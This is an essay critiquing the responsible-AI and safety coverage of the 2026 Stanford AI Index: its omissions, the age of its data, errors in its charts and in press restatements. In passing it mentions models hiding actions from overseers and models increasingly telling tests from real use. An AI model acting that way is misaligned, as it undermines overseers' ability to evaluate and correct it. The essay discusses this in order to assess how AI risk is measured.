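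Some evidence reflects the remaining risk more closely. For example, the Index could record whether each leading model has reached a level of ability that its own developer considers dangerous, or how many hours experts need to get past its safeguards. Neither would fully measure risk, but the first would account for what the model can do and the second for how hard an attacker would try.

### What the 2026 edition leaves out

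The 2026 chapter barely touches several subjects that safety researchers consider central.

Stanford HAI mentions alignment once in the chapter, noting that developers do "alignment testing" internally. The chapter gives no results from these tests, although Anthropic, for one, had published many for Claude Opus 4.5.

The chapter counts interpretability papers as part of transparency research. It doesn't report what researchers have learned about how models work internally, or whether they can use that knowledge to detect dangerous behaviour.

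Dangerous-capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards. The chapter's reporting table lists tests of hacking and weapons-related knowledge, but the chapter gives no scores for them and doesn't discuss thresholds. Readers therefore can't learn from the Index that Claude Opus 4.5, which has three ticks in the table, roughly reached Anthropic's test thresholds for automating AI research.

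**Deceptive behaviour** has no section either. The nearest material is Stanford HAI's description of INTIMA, a benchmark of AI companionship that counts it as a warning sign when a model agrees with a user but shouldn't. Telling people what they want to hear is related to deception, but it is much less worrying than a model hiding its actions from the people overseeing it.

In a safety framework, an AI developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The chapter's definitions refer to frameworks from governments and standards bodies, including the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and NIST, but not to developers' own. Without the developers' frameworks, readers can't check whether companies kept to their own rules.

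Chapter 2, on technical performance, doesn't fill these gaps. Its sections cover language, images and video, reasoning, professional fields, AI agents and robotics. But it discusses flaws in benchmarks at some length and has a part on the safety of self-driving cars, a topic the responsible-AI chapter leaves out.

The Index could have described an important experiment on deception, even if such subjects don't produce neat annual series because each developer runs different tests. It already describes other individual studies that aren't part of an annual series. Chapter 2 has two pages on whether AI models can read clocks, and the responsible-AI chapter summarizes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts involving the companion app Replika, which found six kinds of harm, from verbal abuse to violations of privacy.

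The chapter's five pages on security and safety contain only a map of institutes and the results of two benchmarks. The chapter also covers other parts of responsible AI, and it has good reason to include bias and poor performance in some languages, since these may affect more people today than a deceptive model does. But covering those subjects doesn't explain why the pages on security and safety contain so little.

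### The age of the evidence

The 2026 edition came out in April 2026, but its data vary in age by more than two years.

| Evidence in the 2026 edition | Newest data or models | Approximate age at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings of model capability | March 2026 | 1 month |
| McKinsey's company survey | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Reporting table and HELM Safety | Late 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
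| Models named in the highlight on knowledge and belief | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Models named as "Very Good" on AILuminate | 2024 | At least 16 months |
| Country scores for privacy, bias and cultural diversity | February 2024 | 26 months |

The capability data are mostly newer than the safety data. Chapter 2 includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, while the newest OpenAI model in the HELM Safety chart is GPT-5.1. The hallucination rate chart is an exception, as it also includes models from early 2026. A reader who compares the two chapters to see whether safety is keeping pace is partly comparing different generations of models.

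Even the newest figures age quickly. Chapter 2 gives 31.3% as the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark that it describes as designed to stay difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that its new model scored 98% on a corrected version of that tier. An annual report can't avoid this, but safety conclusions about the models of late 2025 may not hold for much more capable models.

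The country scores are the oldest data in the table. They come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which 138 local researchers answered 1,862 questions about 138 countries between November 2023 and February 2024, before the EU's AI Act became law. The United States and Canada score highest on measures against bias and discrimination. The American score dates from the months after President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025. Stanford HAI gives the survey's dates in the text and mentions the revocation elsewhere in the chapter, but doesn't warn that the American score predates it.

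The McKinsey survey has a similar problem even though it is recent. The share of organizations that said a US presidential executive order on AI had influenced them rose from 19% to 21%. By the second survey, Biden's order had been revoked and President Trump had issued orders with different aims. The chart's label doesn't specify which order it means, so the increase could reflect either more attention to safety or less.

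### Errors in borrowed data

The chapter's map of AI safety institutes comes from the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The accompanying text lists the US AI Safety Institute as operational, under the name "USAISI at NIST". The Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, ten months before the Index came out, and given it more responsibility for supporting American industry. The same passage uses the UK institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, which also dates from 2025.

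The text names Current AI as France's safety institute, but Current AI is an international partnership that funds AI projects in the public interest. France's institute for evaluating AI and its security is INESIA, which the government created in January 2025.

The text also lists Canada and South Korea among countries whose institutes are still "in development", but both launched theirs in November 2024. The conclusion that more governments have set up such bodies still holds, but these mistakes make the map an unreliable guide to which bodies exist and what they do. A map of this kind also can't show a change of purpose, since the American institute would look the same before and after it was renamed.

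The highlights of Chapter 2 seem to contain a more serious error. Stanford HAI reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, based on a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues. According to the chapter, 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid.

The chart, however, labels its figures "Precision@50". Truong and colleagues used statistics to pick out suspicious questions for experts to check. Precision@50 is the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty, so it isn't an error rate for the whole test. The percentages also look wrong, because a share of 50 questions must be a multiple of 2%, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%.

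The chart's numbers make sense if they are counts rather than percentages. For GSM8K, 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious would be a precision of 84%, which matches the maximum that Stanford HAI quotes from the same study. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so 42 faulty ones would be about 3% of it, though there may be others outside the 50. The chart also gives 9% for AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark that the 2026 responsible-AI chapter dropped. That probably means 9 of its 50 most suspicious questions were faulty, so it isn't evidence that 9% of the whole benchmark is.

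### Expert assessment as an alternative

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, takes a different approach by presenting its conclusions mostly in prose. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of more than 30 countries and several international organizations.

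This format suits evidence that doesn't fit in a chart. The experts could report that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and explain that this makes pre-release testing less reliable. They didn't need the same measurement for every year or company. They also discussed the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, which the Index's responsible-AI chapter omits.

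Prose also lets experts say how strong the evidence is. A count gives every paper the same weight, though one careful experiment may reveal more about deception than a thousand paper titles. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025, so they didn't have to wait a full year to cover important developments.

Readers can't recalculate an expert judgement. Another group might weigh the same studies differently, and the wording that a large group can agree on may hide disagreements among its members. Editions are also hard to compare. If one edition calls the evidence for a risk "limited" and the next calls it "growing", the difference could come from new research or new authors.

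The Index makes such comparisons easier because it publishes numbers. Readers can see that the American paper count suddenly halved only because Stanford HAI publishes figures for both years, and they could find the probable mistake about GSM8K because the chart shows individual values. The Index also covers topics outside the scope of the International AI Safety Report, such as company surveys on AI policies and the share of conference papers on responsible AI.

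The two formats would work well together because the Index could supply counts with clear definitions, and the experts could judge how much readers can infer about risk from them. The Index now makes some of those judgements itself, in highlights of two or three sentences that leave little space to discuss uncertainty.

### The case for the annual

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states its mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data". Stanford HAI argues that the field needs neutral measurement because organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data. It also says that the Index shows long-term patterns that news headlines can miss, and it offers the raw data and charts for anyone to download.

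The case for public data is the strongest of these. A journalist or civil servant can get free figures on dozens of subjects, and critics can check them, which few companies make possible for their own claims.

Neutrality is harder when the data come from interested parties. In Chapter 2, Stanford HAI says it assumes company-reported results are accurate, although the same chapter notes that independent tests sometimes give lower scores. The responsible-AI chapter relies less on developers' scores, but only because developers publish so few comparable ones.

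The value of a repeated series depends on measuring it the same way each time. The paper count goes back to 2019 and the incident chart to 2012, so both are long enough to show long-term patterns. The test results don't show such patterns because the staff have replaced benchmarks, suppliers and categories. Stanford HAI acknowledges that standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time don't exist.

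The Index's makers have known about these difficulties for years. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Saurabh Mishra and two members of the Index's steering committee, Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault, identified six challenges in measuring AI's progress and impact, drawing on more than 40 presentations at a Stanford workshop in autumn 2019. They wanted the paper to encourage research into better measures, which fits a reading of the Index as a collection of the best available figures, some of which are poor.

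The Index reaches a wide policy readership. The United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* recommends it as a comprehensive and independent snapshot. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) notes that media outlets and think tanks have cited it for years. This makes the Index a useful shared starting point for debate, but it also means a mistake in a highlight can spread widely.

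### How news and policy writers restate the figures

Zweifel-Keegan, who works for the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI-governance professionals, wrote that AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025. He accurately quoted the highlights of the Index's responsible-AI chapter, but the highlights are wrong. McKinsey had asked which part of each organization had primary responsibility for AI governance, and 17% was the share that named a dedicated AI governance role, up from 14%.

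That is a rise of three percentage points in the share of organizations, which doesn't show how many people hold such jobs. The rise is also within the survey's margin of error of about four points. There was a larger shift of responsibility towards risk and compliance departments, whose share rose from 13% to 19%. Zweifel-Keegan took the 17% as a sign of a rapidly maturing profession and added that the roles were becoming more senior, but the chapter has no figures on seniority.

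He also wrote, wrongly, that the Index had analysed 362 reports from 2025 in two major incident databases. The figure counts incidents rather than reports, and all of them come from the AI Incident Database.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* distinguishes the two databases and gives the correct figures for both. It also suggests that incidents are rising partly because companies use AI more widely, a caveat that the 2026 edition's discussion of incidents doesn't include. But it repeats the fall in the transparency score from 58 to 40 without mentioning that the researchers had scored a different set of companies.

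Lynch reports the same fall in HAI's summary. Her 12 takeaways leave out the incident count and the scarcity of shared safety benchmarks, although the full report combines the two in one of its main findings. Someone who read only the summary would see a warning about secrecy but nothing about how developers test for safety.

The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* says the report documents "mounting safety problems". The Index documents a growing number of reported incidents, which could reflect mounting problems but doesn't prove them. The article also says performance on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 60% to nearly 100%. In the Index, those figures are percentages of a human baseline, and the best model on the benchmark's leaderboard solved 76.8% of the problems. Readers who mistake the 100% for the share of problems solved will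 overestimate capability, and therefore the gap between capability and safety.
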